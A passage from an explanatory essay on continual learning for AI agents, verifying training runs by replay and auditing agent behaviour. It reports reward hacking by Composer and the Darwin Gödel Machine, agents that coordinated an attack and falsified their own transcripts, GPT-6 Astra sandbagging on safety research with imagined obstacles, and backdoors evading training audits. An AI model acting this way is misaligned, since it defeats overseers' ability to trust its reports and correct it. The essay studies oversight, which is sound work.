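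Cursor now uses a similar approach for Composer, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could release a new version about every five hours. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns their reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. The new version must pass a set of tests before release. In a live comparison, users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, but the post doesn't specify which version served as the control.

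Learning from live use also produced unwanted behavior. At first, the developers discarded examples with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

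Cursor Tab, Composer and the Taobao model all update in rounds, about two hours to a day apart, so the operator always has a fixed version to test. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar cycle for research models, in which data is collected on the user's side and all training happens on a central server. Lyft's is the only one of the commercial systems discussed here that changes while it works, and its updates are simple arithmetic on a table of estimates. The commercial evidence therefore supports frequent updates much more than it supports language models that change after every exchange.

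### The case for frozen weights

Some developers prefer to leave the weights unchanged. Salesforce's *Toward Self-Improving Agents* argues that an agent can improve faster if its learning happens in prompts, tools and memory, where people can see, test and undo each change. A failed experiment then wastes seconds instead of days of retraining. Salesforce sells agents of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. The article opens with two teams, one of which has a dramatically better agent after three months, but the teams are imaginary, so the comparison illustrates the claim and is not evidence for it. Its main production example, an automated system at DoorDash, relies on DoorDash's own claims.

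There are technical reasons to agree with Salesforce, however. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new overwrites what it learned before. Adding a note to a file leaves the other notes intact. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* reports a more ambitious view, that developers may never need to update a deployed model's weights if it can keep six months of work experience in its context. That is a prediction about future models, and a model with that much experience in its context could still misapply it.

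An agent can still learn harmful behavior when only its weights are frozen. Shao and colleagues, for example, measured a fall in refusals. Salesforce itself warns that bad changes can persist, and cites an experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program. One version was supposed to raise a score for avoiding false statements, but it got a perfect score by no longer recording the markers that the scorer used to detect false statements. The researchers could trace this because they had kept the earlier versions.

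A fully frozen agent makes sense where rules rarely change, or where an untested change would be more dangerous than an outdated decision.

### Exploration

A learner sometimes has to explore, which means taking an action that doesn't look best, because it can't otherwise find out whether it's wrong about that action.

Suppose the refund agent can offer customers with a scratched table either a discount or a repair kit. Customers would accept the discount 60% of the time and the kit 80%, but the agent doesn't know this. It tries each once, and by chance the first customer accepts the discount and the second refuses the kit. If the agent always picks the option with the better record, it will never offer the kit again, because the kit's recorded acceptance rate stays at 0% and the discount's can't fall that low after one success. The agent has a 12% chance (0.6 × 0.2) of getting stuck like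 this after the first two customers.

Many learners avoid this by choosing at random. The method behind Cursor Tab, for example, lets the model vary its behaviour and then reinforces whatever earned a high reward. Exploration can also be deterministic. The refund agent could offer the kit to every tenth customer, or add a bonus to the score of whichever option it has tried less often. With either rule, the agent would eventually learn that the kit works better.

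A fixed schedule works here because customers with a scratched table don't plan around it. If the agent instead inspected every tenth return for fraud, a fraudster who knew the schedule could avoid being tenth.

### An opponent who can predict the agent

Suppose the shop has two return counters and one inspector. Each hour, the agent decides which counter the inspector will check, and a fraudster takes a broken lamp to one of them. If the fraudster can run the agent's program with its log and seed, he can predict each choice and go to the other counter, so over 10,000 hours the agent is wrong every time.

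Either always checking counter A or always checking counter B would have led to fewer mistakes. Exactly one counter was the wrong one to check each hour, so the mistakes from these two fixed choices add up to 10,000, and one of them must have been wrong at most 5,000 times. Regret is the number of mistakes the learner made beyond those of the best fixed choice, so here it is at least 5,000. The same bound holds for any deterministic learner if the opponent can run it in advance.

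A randomised method can do far better. Hedge, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the 1990s, chooses more often the action that has made fewer mistakes so far. If A would have been wrong L_A times and B would have been wrong L_B times, the probability of choosing A is

e^(−ηL_A) / (e^(−ηL_A) + e^(−ηL_B))

The number η sets how strongly Hedge reacts to past mistakes. With η = 0.0235, an action with 100 more mistakes than the other still has a probability of 8.7%.

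The guarantee comes from following the sum of the two weights, W = e^(−ηL_A) + e^(−ηL_B), which starts at 2. If Hedge has a probability q of being wrong in one round, that round multiplies W by at most e^(−ηq + η²/8). After T rounds with M expected mistakes, W is therefore at most 2e^(−ηM + η²T/8). But W can't be less than the weight of the better action, e^(−ηL), where L is that action's number of mistakes. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

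M − L ≤ (ln 2)/η + ηT/8

A small η increases the first term because Hedge shifts towards the better action slowly, while a large η increases the second because Hedge responds too strongly to individual rounds. For 10,000 rounds, η = 0.0235 makes each term about 29.4, so the expected regret is at most about 59.

At the return counters, Hedge would make at most about 5,059 mistakes on average, however the fraudster behaved. Luck would typically change the total by no more than about 50. The limit on the average holds even if the fraudster knows the method, all the past choices and the current probabilities, as long as he can't see the next draw. If he has the seed, he can predict every draw, and the agent is wrong 10,000 times again.

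The bound also assumes that the agent learns after each round how both actions would have done. This is easy with two counters, because an inspection that finds no lamp means the lamp went to the other counter. Most agents learn only about the action they took, so they need other methods, which have weaker guarantees.

### A secret seed that the operator reveals later

This seems to force a choice between an agent that an auditor can repeat and an agent that a fraudster can't predict. But the auditor needs the seed only afterwards, so the operator can commit to it in advance and reveal it later:

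1. Before the month begins, the operator draws a secret 256-bit seed and publishes its SHA-256 hash.
2. During the month, the software calculates each random draw from the seed and the number of the decision, using a cryptographic function.
3. When the month is over, the operator reveals the seed. The auditor checks it against the published hash, recalculates every draw and compares the agent's choices with the log.

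The hash commits the operator to one seed, but it hides that seed only if there are too many possible seeds to try. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, and a machine that tests a billion a second would find it in under five seconds.

The random-number generator must also be cryptographic, which most generators used in machine learning are not. Python's default generator, the Mersenne Twister, always produces the same sequence from the same seed, but someone who sees 624 of its 32-bit outputs in a row can calculate all the later ones. With a cryptographic generator, Hedge's bound holds against any opponent who can't break the cryptography.

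Secrecy has to last for the whole month. An employee could leak the seed, or the fraudster could watch which way the inspector walks before he joins a queue. Once the operator reveals the seed, the agent needs a new one for its next decisions, and the old seed must not help anyone work out the new one.

The operator might also cheat by simulating the month with thousands of seeds before publishing the hash, then picking one that rarely sends the inspector to a friend's counter. To prevent this, the auditor can supply a random number after the operator publishes the hash, and the software can combine it with the operator's seed so that neither of them controls the draws. The operator could still claim to have lost the seed if she expected the audit to go badly, so a third party should hold a sealed copy.

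If these assumptions hold, the reply succeeds because the choices are unpredictable when they are made and repeatable afterwards. The rest of the update still has to be deterministic, and the log has to be complete, because the seed reproduces only the random draws. The main drawback is a slower audit. If the operator reveals the seed once a month, an improper choice on the first day can go unchecked for a month, unless the auditor receives the seed earlier in confidence.

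A secret seed doesn't protect against weaknesses that don't depend on the random draws. If the refund agent accepts anyone's claim to be the manager, a fraudster can exploit that without predicting the agent's next choice.

### One change of refund policy, handled by different agents

Suppose the shop lowers its limit for refunds without a receipt from $50 to $30 on the first of a 30-day month. Each day, 20 customers without receipts ask to return something priced between the two limits. On the morning of the 10th, a fraudster posing as the manager tells the agent that regular customers are exempt. Eight regular customers a day can then get refunds they shouldn't, until the manager discovers the problem on the evening of the 14th.

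The continual agent learns from each correction immediately, so it follows the new limit once the manager corrects it after its second mistake. It learns from the fraudster's correction just as quickly. The scheduled agent collects corrections during the day and trains on them at night. The manager reads them before the update takes effect and notices that she didn't write the fraudster's correction.

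Another version of the scheduled agent also caps each update at a divergence of 0.01 on requests like these. It starts with a 99% chance of granting the refund and needs 20 nightly updates to bring that chance below 1%. The frozen agent keeps the old limit until the shop replaces it at the end of the month.

| Agent | Mistakes after the limit changes | Mistakes after the false correction | Total |
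|---|---|---|---|
| Continual updates | 2 | 40 | 42 |
| Nightly updates, with review and replay | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| The same, with a cap on each update | About 200 | 0 | About 200 |
| Frozen for the month | 600 | 0 | 600 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how differently the restrictions can affect the result. Determinism adds almost nothing to any of these totals. Even with a sevenfold slowdown, nightly training finishes before the shop opens. If the continual agent retrains its weights in one minute after a correction, the same slowdown adds six minutes. With a relevant customer every half hour, that is an average of 0.2 extra mistakes per correction. The cap on each update adds far more mistakes, because it limits a deliberate change of policy in the same way as unwanted drift.

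The nightly agent makes fewer mistakes only because the manager catches the false correction during the pause. If she missed it, the agent would learn it one night later and make 32 mistakes before she discovered it. Its total would then be 52, compared with the continual agent's 42. Continual learning also does better if real changes are frequent and false corrections are rare. For example, if there were a new rule every day, the nightly agent would always be a day behind.

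Replay helps with the repair. If the nightly agent had learned the false rule, the manager could restore the checkpoint from before the 10th, delete the correction and rerun the later updates. She could do the same for a continual agent that had kept a complete log, though she might have to repeat hundreds of updates. In both cases she would also have to check what the agent had learned from refunds it granted under the false rule.

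The frozen agent's 600 mistakes are the easiest to avoid, because the shop announced the new limit and the manager could have changed it on the first day in ordinary code that checks every refund. Learning is more valuable for changes that nobody announces or that are hard to write as a rule.

Those are also the changes an agent is most likely to misunderstand. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that one user's reply may imply several changes that apply under different conditions, or give no reliable basis for a lasting change. If the manager says in December, "Let this one go, it's a gift," she might mean this customer, all gifts or only the holiday season. An agent that updates nightly can compare her remark with the day's other corrections before it learns anything, but it may still have to ask her what she meant.

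## Checking that a training run happened as declared

Suppose the furniture shop pays an outside company to run its weekly training. The company returns new weights and claims that it started from last week's checkpoint, used only the week's corrected cases and ran the agreed code. The shop can't confirm any of this by looking at the weights. The company might have skipped half the training to save money, or an employee might have added a few examples that teach the agent to approve a friend's refunds.

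For a run of n steps, the company's claim is that

sᵢ = U(sᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) for every i from 1 to n

Here s₀ is the agreed starting state, xᵢ is the declared data for step i, U is the agreed update rule, and sₙ contains the delivered weights. The claim is false if any of the n equations is false.

The surest check is to repeat the whole run and compare hashes. The shop could do this every week for a ten-minute update, but hardly anyone could repeat a run that used 48 chips for a month. Researchers have therefore looked for checks that take less work than the training did.

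### Why a near match leaves room for cheating

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed that the trainer keep a log of intermediate weights and the examples in each batch. A verifier picks stretches of the log, reruns the training between two saved states and compares the resulting weights with those in the log. They meant the method to settle who owns a stolen model and to catch unreliable workers when many computers share a training job. They argued that forging a log by working backwards from the final weights would take at least as much computation as honest training.

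Their verifier couldn't expect identical bits, because different chips round differently. It therefore accepted any result close enough to the logged one. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the condition, which in the notation used here is

d(sᵢ, U(sᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

where d measures the distance between two sets of weights and ε is the tolerance.

The tolerance has to be large enough to allow for rounding errors, but a dishonest trainer can use it to hide small changes. Suppose ε is 0.001 and the trainer shifts one weight by 0.001 in the same direction at every step. Every step passes the check, but after 1,000 steps the shifts add up to 1. In the one-weight model, the total could never exceed 0.005 because training shrinks earlier differences, but deep networks have no such limit in general.

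Other researchers soon forged logs that passed. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) cites several such results and attributes them to the errors that the verifier has to tolerate. The argument about working backwards didn't rule out these forgeries, because a forger only has to produce a log that the verifier accepts, not reconstruct honest training. Verifiers also made forgery easier by concentrating on the steps with the largest weight changes, since a trainer who knows this can keep the changes in false steps small.

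*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added two checks under the name "proof-of-training-data". First, the trainer commits to the random seed in advance, which makes it harder to try many seeds and keep a convenient one. Second, the verifier tests whether a checkpoint does unusually well on a batch that the trainer claims to have just used. A model temporarily overfits to examples it has just seen, so an unusually good result makes the claim more credible. Choi and colleagues report that their checks caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time.

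The overfitting test is much better at showing that the trainer used the declared examples than that the trainer used nothing else. Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that a model can show all the expected overfitting and still have trained on undeclared, poisoned data. An overseer worried about backdoors most needs to detect this case.

### Recording how the trainer rounded

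If honestly repeating a training run always gives identical bits, the verifier doesn't need to allow for small numerical differences, and any mismatch shows that something was not done as declared. OPEN-1B gets identical bits by making every chip do the same arithmetic. Srivastava and colleagues let chips add numbers in different orders and correct the result afterwards.

The trainer and the auditor both calculate in a 64-bit format and round the output of each layer to 32 bits. The 64-bit results from their chips usually differ only in the last digits, which the rounding removes. But when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, the two results can round to different numbers.

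The same problem occurs when numbers are rounded to whole numbers. Suppose the trainer's chip calculates 2.4999 and rounds it to 2, while the auditor's calculates 2.5001 and would round it to 3. If the trainer records "down", the auditor can round down too and get 2.

However, the auditor must not copy every rounding decision. If the trainer calculates 3.0001 and the auditor 2.9999, both values round to 3, but an auditor who followed the trainer "down" would get 2. The trainer therefore records a direction only for values far enough from the number they round to, and marks the others "ignore".

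Srivastava and colleagues trained an image classifier with 23 million weights and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, on three types of NVIDIA chip. The trainer and the auditor got identical weights whichever chips they used. With this method, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

Storage is a bigger obstacle. The auditor needed only about 25 of the recorded decisions per step, fewer than one in ten million, but the trainer can't tell in advance which ones, so it has to store them all. Storing them took about 18 megabytes for a 512-token step of GPT-2. At the same rate per token, a run of 400 billion tokens would need about 14 petabytes, even for GPT-2, which is less than a tenth the size of OPEN-1B.

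The record also gives a dishonest trainer some choice. In each close case, the trainer can record either direction and the auditor will follow it, so n close cases allow up to 2ⁿ different models. Srivastava and colleagues think a trainer is unlikely to find one with a particular backdoor, because all of them come from the agreed data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to later work.

In one scheme, the auditor repeats the entire training run. If the final hashes differ, the auditor and the trainer compare hashes from the middle of the run, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. With 80,000 saved hashes, they need at most 17 comparisons to find the first one that differs. A judge can then repeat just the short stretch of training between that hash and the one before it, instead of taking either side's word.

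### Finding the first disputed operation

In *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a client gives the same job to two or more companies. If their results differ, a referee works out who is wrong by narrowing the dispute down to a single operation. The client can be the referee, using an ordinary computer.

Suppose the run had 80,000 steps and each company saved 20 evenly spaced checkpoints. The referee compares the checkpoints' hashes and finds the first that differs, which narrows the dispute to the 4,000 steps before it. Both companies rerun those steps and save 20 new checkpoints, which narrows it to 200 steps. Two more rounds narrow it to 10 steps and then to one. By then, each company has rerun 4,210 steps, or about 5% of the training.

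For that one step, each company lists every operation in order, such as a matrix multiplication or an optimizer update, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee looks at the first entry where the lists differ:

- If the operation itself differs, for example because one company changed a setting, the referee compares it with the client's specification.
- If an input differs, each company has to prove that its version comes from the agreed data, the last undisputed checkpoint or an earlier operation. Only the honest company can do so.
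- If only the output differs, the referee repeats that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

The method works only if at least one company is honest. If both cheat in different ways, the referee exposes one of them and accepts the other's false result. If both return the same false result, there is no dispute to settle. The client also pays for the training at least twice, and the companies must use reproducible arithmetic. Arun and colleagues used an early version of RepOps, the library behind OPEN-1B. That version increased the time needed to train a language model with a billion weights by 67% on one type of NVIDIA chip and by 374% on a less powerful one, and it worked only when the whole model ran on a single chip.

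### Replaying a cluster's step on one chip

Donaghy and colleagues published OPEN-1B's data and training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step, so that many people can each check a small part of the run without anyone having to repeat all of it.

Suppose an auditor wants to check step 50,037. With a single chip, she can do the work of all 48 in turn:

1. She downloads the checkpoint from step 50,000. It contains the weights, the optimizer state and the position in the data stream, including any text left over from the previous document.
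2. Her computer rebuilds the text for the next step, which consists of 1,152 windows.
3. It takes on the role of the cluster's first chip, processes that chip's 24 windows in six groups of four and averages the gradients. It then does the same for the second chip, and so on.
4. It adds up the gradients of the first eight chips, which formed one machine in the original cluster, and multiplies the total by one eighth. The other five machines follow.
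5. It combines the six machines' gradients in the same pairs as the cluster did. The first is added to the second and the third to the fourth, and those two sums are added together. The sum of the fifth and sixth comes last. The computer multiplies the result by one sixth.
6. The optimizer updates the weights, and the auditor compares a hash of the new state with the published hash for step 50,001.
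7. She repeats this until she reaches step 50,037.

The computer keeps a running total for the current machine and a few finished sums, some of which can be stored on disk, so it never has to hold all 48 gradients at once. Each gradient covers 1.61 billion weights and takes up about 6.4 gigabytes in a 32-bit format.

If all the hashes match, the auditor has confirmed 37 of the equations in the claim. She had to replay the first 36 steps anyway, because the nearest checkpoint was at step 50,000. She hasn't checked how the run reached that checkpoint, which is left to other auditors. If auditors check every step, the equations form a chain back to the starting weights, which anyone can regenerate from the published seed, 42.

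One H100 would take about 15 minutes per step and about two years and five months for the whole run, based on the speed that Donaghy and colleagues measured on a machine with eight H100s. An ordinary gaming computer would take longer. The team therefore proposes a collective audit in which many people each certify individual steps.

### How many steps to check

At about 4.72 million tokens per step, training on 400 billion tokens would take roughly 85,000 steps. The actual count was 80,957 because the batches were smaller at the start and twice as large at the end.

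If k of N steps are false and the auditors check s different steps at random, the probability that they miss every false step is about (1 − k/N)ˢ. If 1% of the steps are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one of 80,957 steps is false, 1,000 checks find it with a probability of 1,000/80,957, or about 1.2%.

| False steps | Chance of finding one with 300 checks | With 1,000 checks | With 10,000 checks |
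|---|---|---|---|
| 810 (1%) | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 81 (0.1%) | 26% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 3.6% | 12% | 73% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 12% |

Random checks are therefore good at catching a trainer who skips a noticeable share of the work to save money, but poor at catching a backdoor, which may need very few false steps. One step of OPEN-1B processes 1,152 windows of text, enough to include the few poisoned examples that a backdoor can take. A false step can also do more than one honest step could, because the state after it can contain any weights.

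Checking later steps doesn't expose the fraud because, as Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) note in *ReplayAudit*, a trainer can calculate every later step correctly from the altered state. In OPEN-1B, auditors could confirm 80,956 steps and still fail to detect a compromised model if they missed the one false step.

The figures in the table assume that an auditor can go straight to any step. In OPEN-1B, an auditor has to replay about 50 steps on average to reach a random one. Checking 300 random steps therefore means replaying about 13,000, after allowing for overlaps, which takes about four and a half months on one H100. The extra steps count as checks too. The chance of finding a single false step, wherever it is, equals the share of the run that auditors have replayed, so the extra steps raise that chance to about 16%.

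Auditors could instead replay three whole stretches between checkpoints, which would also cover 300 steps but take only about three days. The 95% figure would then no longer apply. If the 810 false steps were consecutive, they would fall within nine or ten of the run's 810 stretches, and three random stretches would include one of these only about 3% of the time.

It is also better to assign steps to volunteers than to let them all choose at random. If they chose at random, they would need about 960,000 checks on average to cover every step, nearly 12 times as many as with assigned steps. An assigned volunteer could still report a match without doing the work. Others will rerun a step after a reported mismatch, so a false one is easy to expose, but they have no reason to rerun a step after a reported match. Important steps therefore need more than one auditor.

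Xia and colleagues try to improve how an auditor of fine-tuning chooses which steps to check. The trainer first seals all the records with hashes, so that nobody can change them after learning which steps the auditor has chosen. The auditor then picks some steps at random from those with unusual changes in loss or weights, and others from the rest of the run.

Targeting unusual steps worked well only for conspicuous deviations. In 200-step runs on a model with 7 billion weights, the group of unusual steps contained nine of 15 steps with a wrong learning rate but only one of 15 skipped updates. Xia and colleagues then used a smaller model to time audits planned to have at least a 90% chance of picking a false step. The targeted audit took 49% and 67% less time than a purely random one for two kinds of learning-rate error, but 38% more for skipped updates that looked normal. These savings are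 optimistic, because the researchers knew where the false steps were when they set the number of checks. A dishonest trainer can also report false figures that look normal, which the auditor will detect only after replaying the step.

Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, argues that requiring most organisations to reproduce a trillion-weight model in full makes little sense at 2026 prices. He suggests starting with small models, accepting checks of only part of a run and having a neutral consortium publish the results. This seems realistic for catching large shortcuts, but it would leave the largest models exposed to a single falsified training step, because outsiders can afford to replay only a smaller share of a larger run.

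Most agents' updates are much smaller. If the furniture shop's auditor can replay every step of Thursday's training run overnight, she doesn't need to sample them. Her main difficulty is the starting model, which the shop probably got from a vendor that hasn't published its data or checkpoints.

### How auditable OPEN-1B is

Donaghy and colleagues call OPEN-1B "fully auditable" and claim that a single hash for the whole run "definitively proves" that they trained the model as declared. A hash proves only that nobody has changed the record since it was hashed. Somebody has to replay the training steps to check whether the record is true.

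The report gives no count of the steps that outsiders have checked, and its evidence comes from restarts on the team's own cluster. Every step may be open to checking, but that doesn't mean anyone independent has checked a substantial share of them.

The auditors also depend on Gensyn's proprietary library, so they will repeat any mistake in it. For example, replay would not have revealed the faulty attention kernel that the team found during development, because the kernel would have returned the same zeros for the auditor. A matching hash shows that the same software produced the same result, not that the software correctly implements the published recipe. To test that, someone would have to write a second version of the library independently and get the same bits.

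Gensyn has a commercial interest in this work. Srivastava and colleagues describe its business as building a network of untrusted graphics chips for machine learning, which customers will use only if they can check the results. Eight of the nine people who wrote *Verde* also worked there. This is a reason to want outside tests of the claims about cost and coverage, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from a successful replay, because anyone can rerun the same step.

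Harmful data can also pass the audit if the trainer declares it. OPEN-1B's dataset contains about 332 million documents, most of them web pages. Reading them all at one per second would take more than ten years. Poisoned pages planted on the web before the team's sources collected them would pass, just as the fraudster's false correction did in the shop. Donaghy and colleagues claim to detect only backdoors that come from undisclosed data, and Xia and colleagues likewise exclude harmful data that the trainer has openly committed to.

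The audit covers only pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to continue text. Developers usually then train the model on instructions and with reinforcement learning before using it as an agent. Each of these stages, and every later update, would need its own log and replay. Confirming all 80,957 pretraining steps verifies how the base model was trained, but not how any agent was later trained from it.

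### Keeping data and weights secret

Anyone can audit OPEN-1B because everything about it is public. The furniture shop can't publish its customers' conversations, and its vendor may not want to share the model's weights.

The simplest answer is to let one trusted auditor see everything under a confidentiality agreement and publish only whether the hashes match. Others then have to trust the auditor, and Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only if the trainer is willing to show the auditor the weights. Published hashes can also leak information, because a short record such as "refund refused, $40 lamp" is as easy to guess as a short seed. Xia and colleagues prevent this by adding 256 secret random bits to each record before hashing it.

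A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a calculation followed certain rules, without revealing anything else about the data or the weights. The main obstacle is speed. In early 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program itself. The technology is improving quickly. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for a network with about 10 million weights. Liu and Sharma cite a 2025 system that takes less than a second per update for a model of that size.

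That is still far from practical for large models. OPEN-1B has about 160 times as many weights as a model with 10 million. If proving one training step took one second for the smaller model and the time grew only in proportion to the number of weights, proving all 80,957 of OPEN-1B's steps would take about five months, compared with 28 days for the training. OPEN-1B's very large batches would probably make the proof much slower still. Even a complete proof would only tie the model to a hash of the dataset, so someone would still have to find out what the dataset contains.

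Trusted hardware is much faster. Some chips, including NVIDIA's H100, can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement of what they ran. The client then has to trust the chip's maker and trust that its signing keys stay secret. Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose all security guarantees if an attacker extracts the key from even one chip.

Liu and Sharma offer a compromise that keeps the training method private. Their software takes a small fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays randomly chosen updates on the trainer's own machine. To alter the weights without changing the fingerprint, a trainer has to change many of them at once, which makes the alteration easier to catch in a replay. For a model with 2 billion weights, the software increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

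The fast version relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's machine, and it assumes the trainer can't copy or modify that program. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption. It is riskier than relying on a hash function, because a determined trainer has full control of the machine and plenty of time to study the program. The software also replays only some of the updates, so the chance of catching a single false one depends on how many it replays.

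## What replay tells an overseer about behaviour

Confirming that a training run happened as declared doesn't explain what the agent does afterwards. Suppose the furniture shop's refund agent pays a customer $900 for a dining table that never came back. The owner wants to know why, and how to stop it happening again. The case for using replay here is an argument with five premises:

1. The record of what the agent saw, did and learned is complete.
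2. Replay restores the agent that acted.
3. Changing one input and running again reveals what that input did.
4. The overseer can judge what she finds.
5. The finding leads to a correction that works.

If all five hold, the owner can return to the moment before the payment, find the note or training example responsible, remove it and check that the agent now refuses.

### Records that an agent can alter

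In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let three outside researchers, two of them from the nonprofit METR, investigate on its premises for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other.

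The researchers learned from these records that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack grew out of joint projects to fool the program that scored their tests, and the agents seemed to want to understand the scorer more than to steal answers. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, although as far as METR knows, OpenAI had built no such check. This mistaken belief explains why the agents put so much effort into altering their own transcripts, and a bare list of commands would not have revealed it.

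They partly succeeded. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent had made the record show a different command from the one that had run, though always on a small scale. Some of the agents' communication was also missing from the data. The researchers had to point out gaps in the transcripts before OpenAI gave them a fuller set on their third visit.

In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) argues that overseers should treat an agent's transcripts as untrusted and protect the recording software as security-critical infrastructure. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

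An investigation can still succeed without a perfect record. Rein agrees that today's agents still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour and that the recent incidents left plenty of evidence. Re-execution can also expose some false entries. If the log shows a harmless command, the overseer can run it in a restored copy of the agent's workspace and compare the resulting files with the saved ones, which would often differ if the agent had run a different command.

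Repeating a weight update doesn't show whether the agent's transcript is accurate, because the trainer learns from the transcript as written. If the agent falsified it, the auditor's replay will use the same false text and produce the same hash. The log will still be an accurate record of the text the agent learned from, even though that text misreports what the agent did.

### Restoring the agent and locating faults

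Recorded replay only returns stored replies, so it doesn't restore the agent. To restore it, the owner needs the full checkpoint from the moment of the payment, including memory, and software that recomputes the agent's words. If those words match the log, she has good evidence that she is studying the right agent. If the shop rents its model from a company that has since withdrawn it, she can only read what the agent wrote.

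A mismatch can be informative too, because it may reveal a hardware fault. Sometimes a chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. If correct replays match bit for bit, even an error in the last digit shows up as a mismatch. In their 2023 report on the Gemini models, Google's engineers wrote that they expected such faults to affect training every week or two and used deterministic replay to isolate the incorrect computations.

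Suppose the gradient suddenly jumps during a run on 48 chips, and the jump comes from chip 12. An engineer restores the state from just before the jump and repeats chip 12's share of the work twice:

| Repeat on chip 12 | Repeat on another chip | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| No jump | No jump | A temporary hardware fault |
| Jump | No jump | A lasting fault in chip 12 |
| Jump | Jump | The data, the software or the settings |

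The case in the last row requires the most work, because replay has ruled out a hardware fault without identifying the bug. The engineer has to replace one component at a time, as Donaghy and colleagues did when OPEN-1B's training became unstable.

This method may already be practical for very large models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) claims bitwise reproducibility across training and inference for a family of models. The largest has 1.6 trillion weights, about a thousand times as many as OPEN-1B. Fault location also depends less on the overseer's judgement than any other use of replay, because everyone agrees that a chip should return the right number.

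### Changing one input to a run

To find the cause of the $900 payment, the owner could branch the run just before it, remove one note from the agent's memory and see what happens. ActiveGraph, the log-based agent system described earlier, can do this and then list every object and relation that differs between the two runs. Nakajima treats these differences as consequences of the change. But the model runs live after the branching point, so some of the differences may come from random sampling.

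The owner therefore also needs branches in which she changes nothing. Suppose she runs 20 branches with the note and 20 without it. If the agent pays in 18 of the first group and 3 of the second, the note very probably matters. If it pays in 3 of the first and 2 of the second, the original payment was probably an unlucky draw, and removing the note would do little. In either case, a single pair of branches could show the agent paying with the note and refusing without it. Using the original seed in both branches removes some noise, but once the two runs differ by a word, the same random draws apply to different lists of candidate words.

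Comparing an agent's results on matched tasks can reveal underperformance that individual transcripts don't. OpenAI's researchers noticed that their model GPT-6 Astra was abandoning working solutions and reporting imaginary obstacles during safety research. According to the OpenAI report quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, most of the recorded reasoning contained no obvious decision to do badly, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. The researchers then gave Astra matched coding tasks with different framings. It met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the task was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities work.

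The experiment showed an effect but not the motive behind it. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, sees no evidence of a strategy and suggests that the model found the tasks suspicious but didn't want to refuse openly. An instruction to be careful made the gap 50% larger, which is consistent with his explanation but doesn't prove it.

Unlike an exact replay, an edited record can also give the agent new signs that it is artificial. If the owner deletes a customer's first message but leaves a later reply that refers to it, the agent may suspect a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that more capable models get better at spotting inconsistencies in tool responses and synthetic data. Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model behave better. OpenAI found that models that tend to reason about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

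When many agents are involved, studying even a small change can take a lot of computation. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether the Hugging Face attack would have happened without one message. She can't use the other agents' recorded replies, because those agents had read the message or dealt with agents that had read it. She would have to run hundreds of them live, several times.

### Leaving out one training example

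If the agent learned to make the payment through its weights, the owner can retrain it without a suspicious example. Let D be the training data, x the example and r the seed, and let b be the percentage of test cases in which the trained agent pays without a receipt. The effect of x in this run is

b(D, r) − b(D without x, r)

With deterministic training, the owner can calculate this difference exactly for her tests. She can then see whether this particular agent would have behaved differently without the example, but not whether similar examples usually have that effect.

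The results below are invented. The first row uses the original seed.

| Seed | Pays, trained with x | Pays, trained without x | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 48% | +14 points |
| Second | 55% | 57% | −2 points |
| Third | 60% | 51% | +9 points |
| Fourth | 58% | 61% | −3 points |
| Fifth | 63% | 56% | +7 points |

In the first row, the example adds 14 points for the owner's agent. If she stopped there, she would miss that the average over five seeds is 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to +14. The example may therefore have no general effect.

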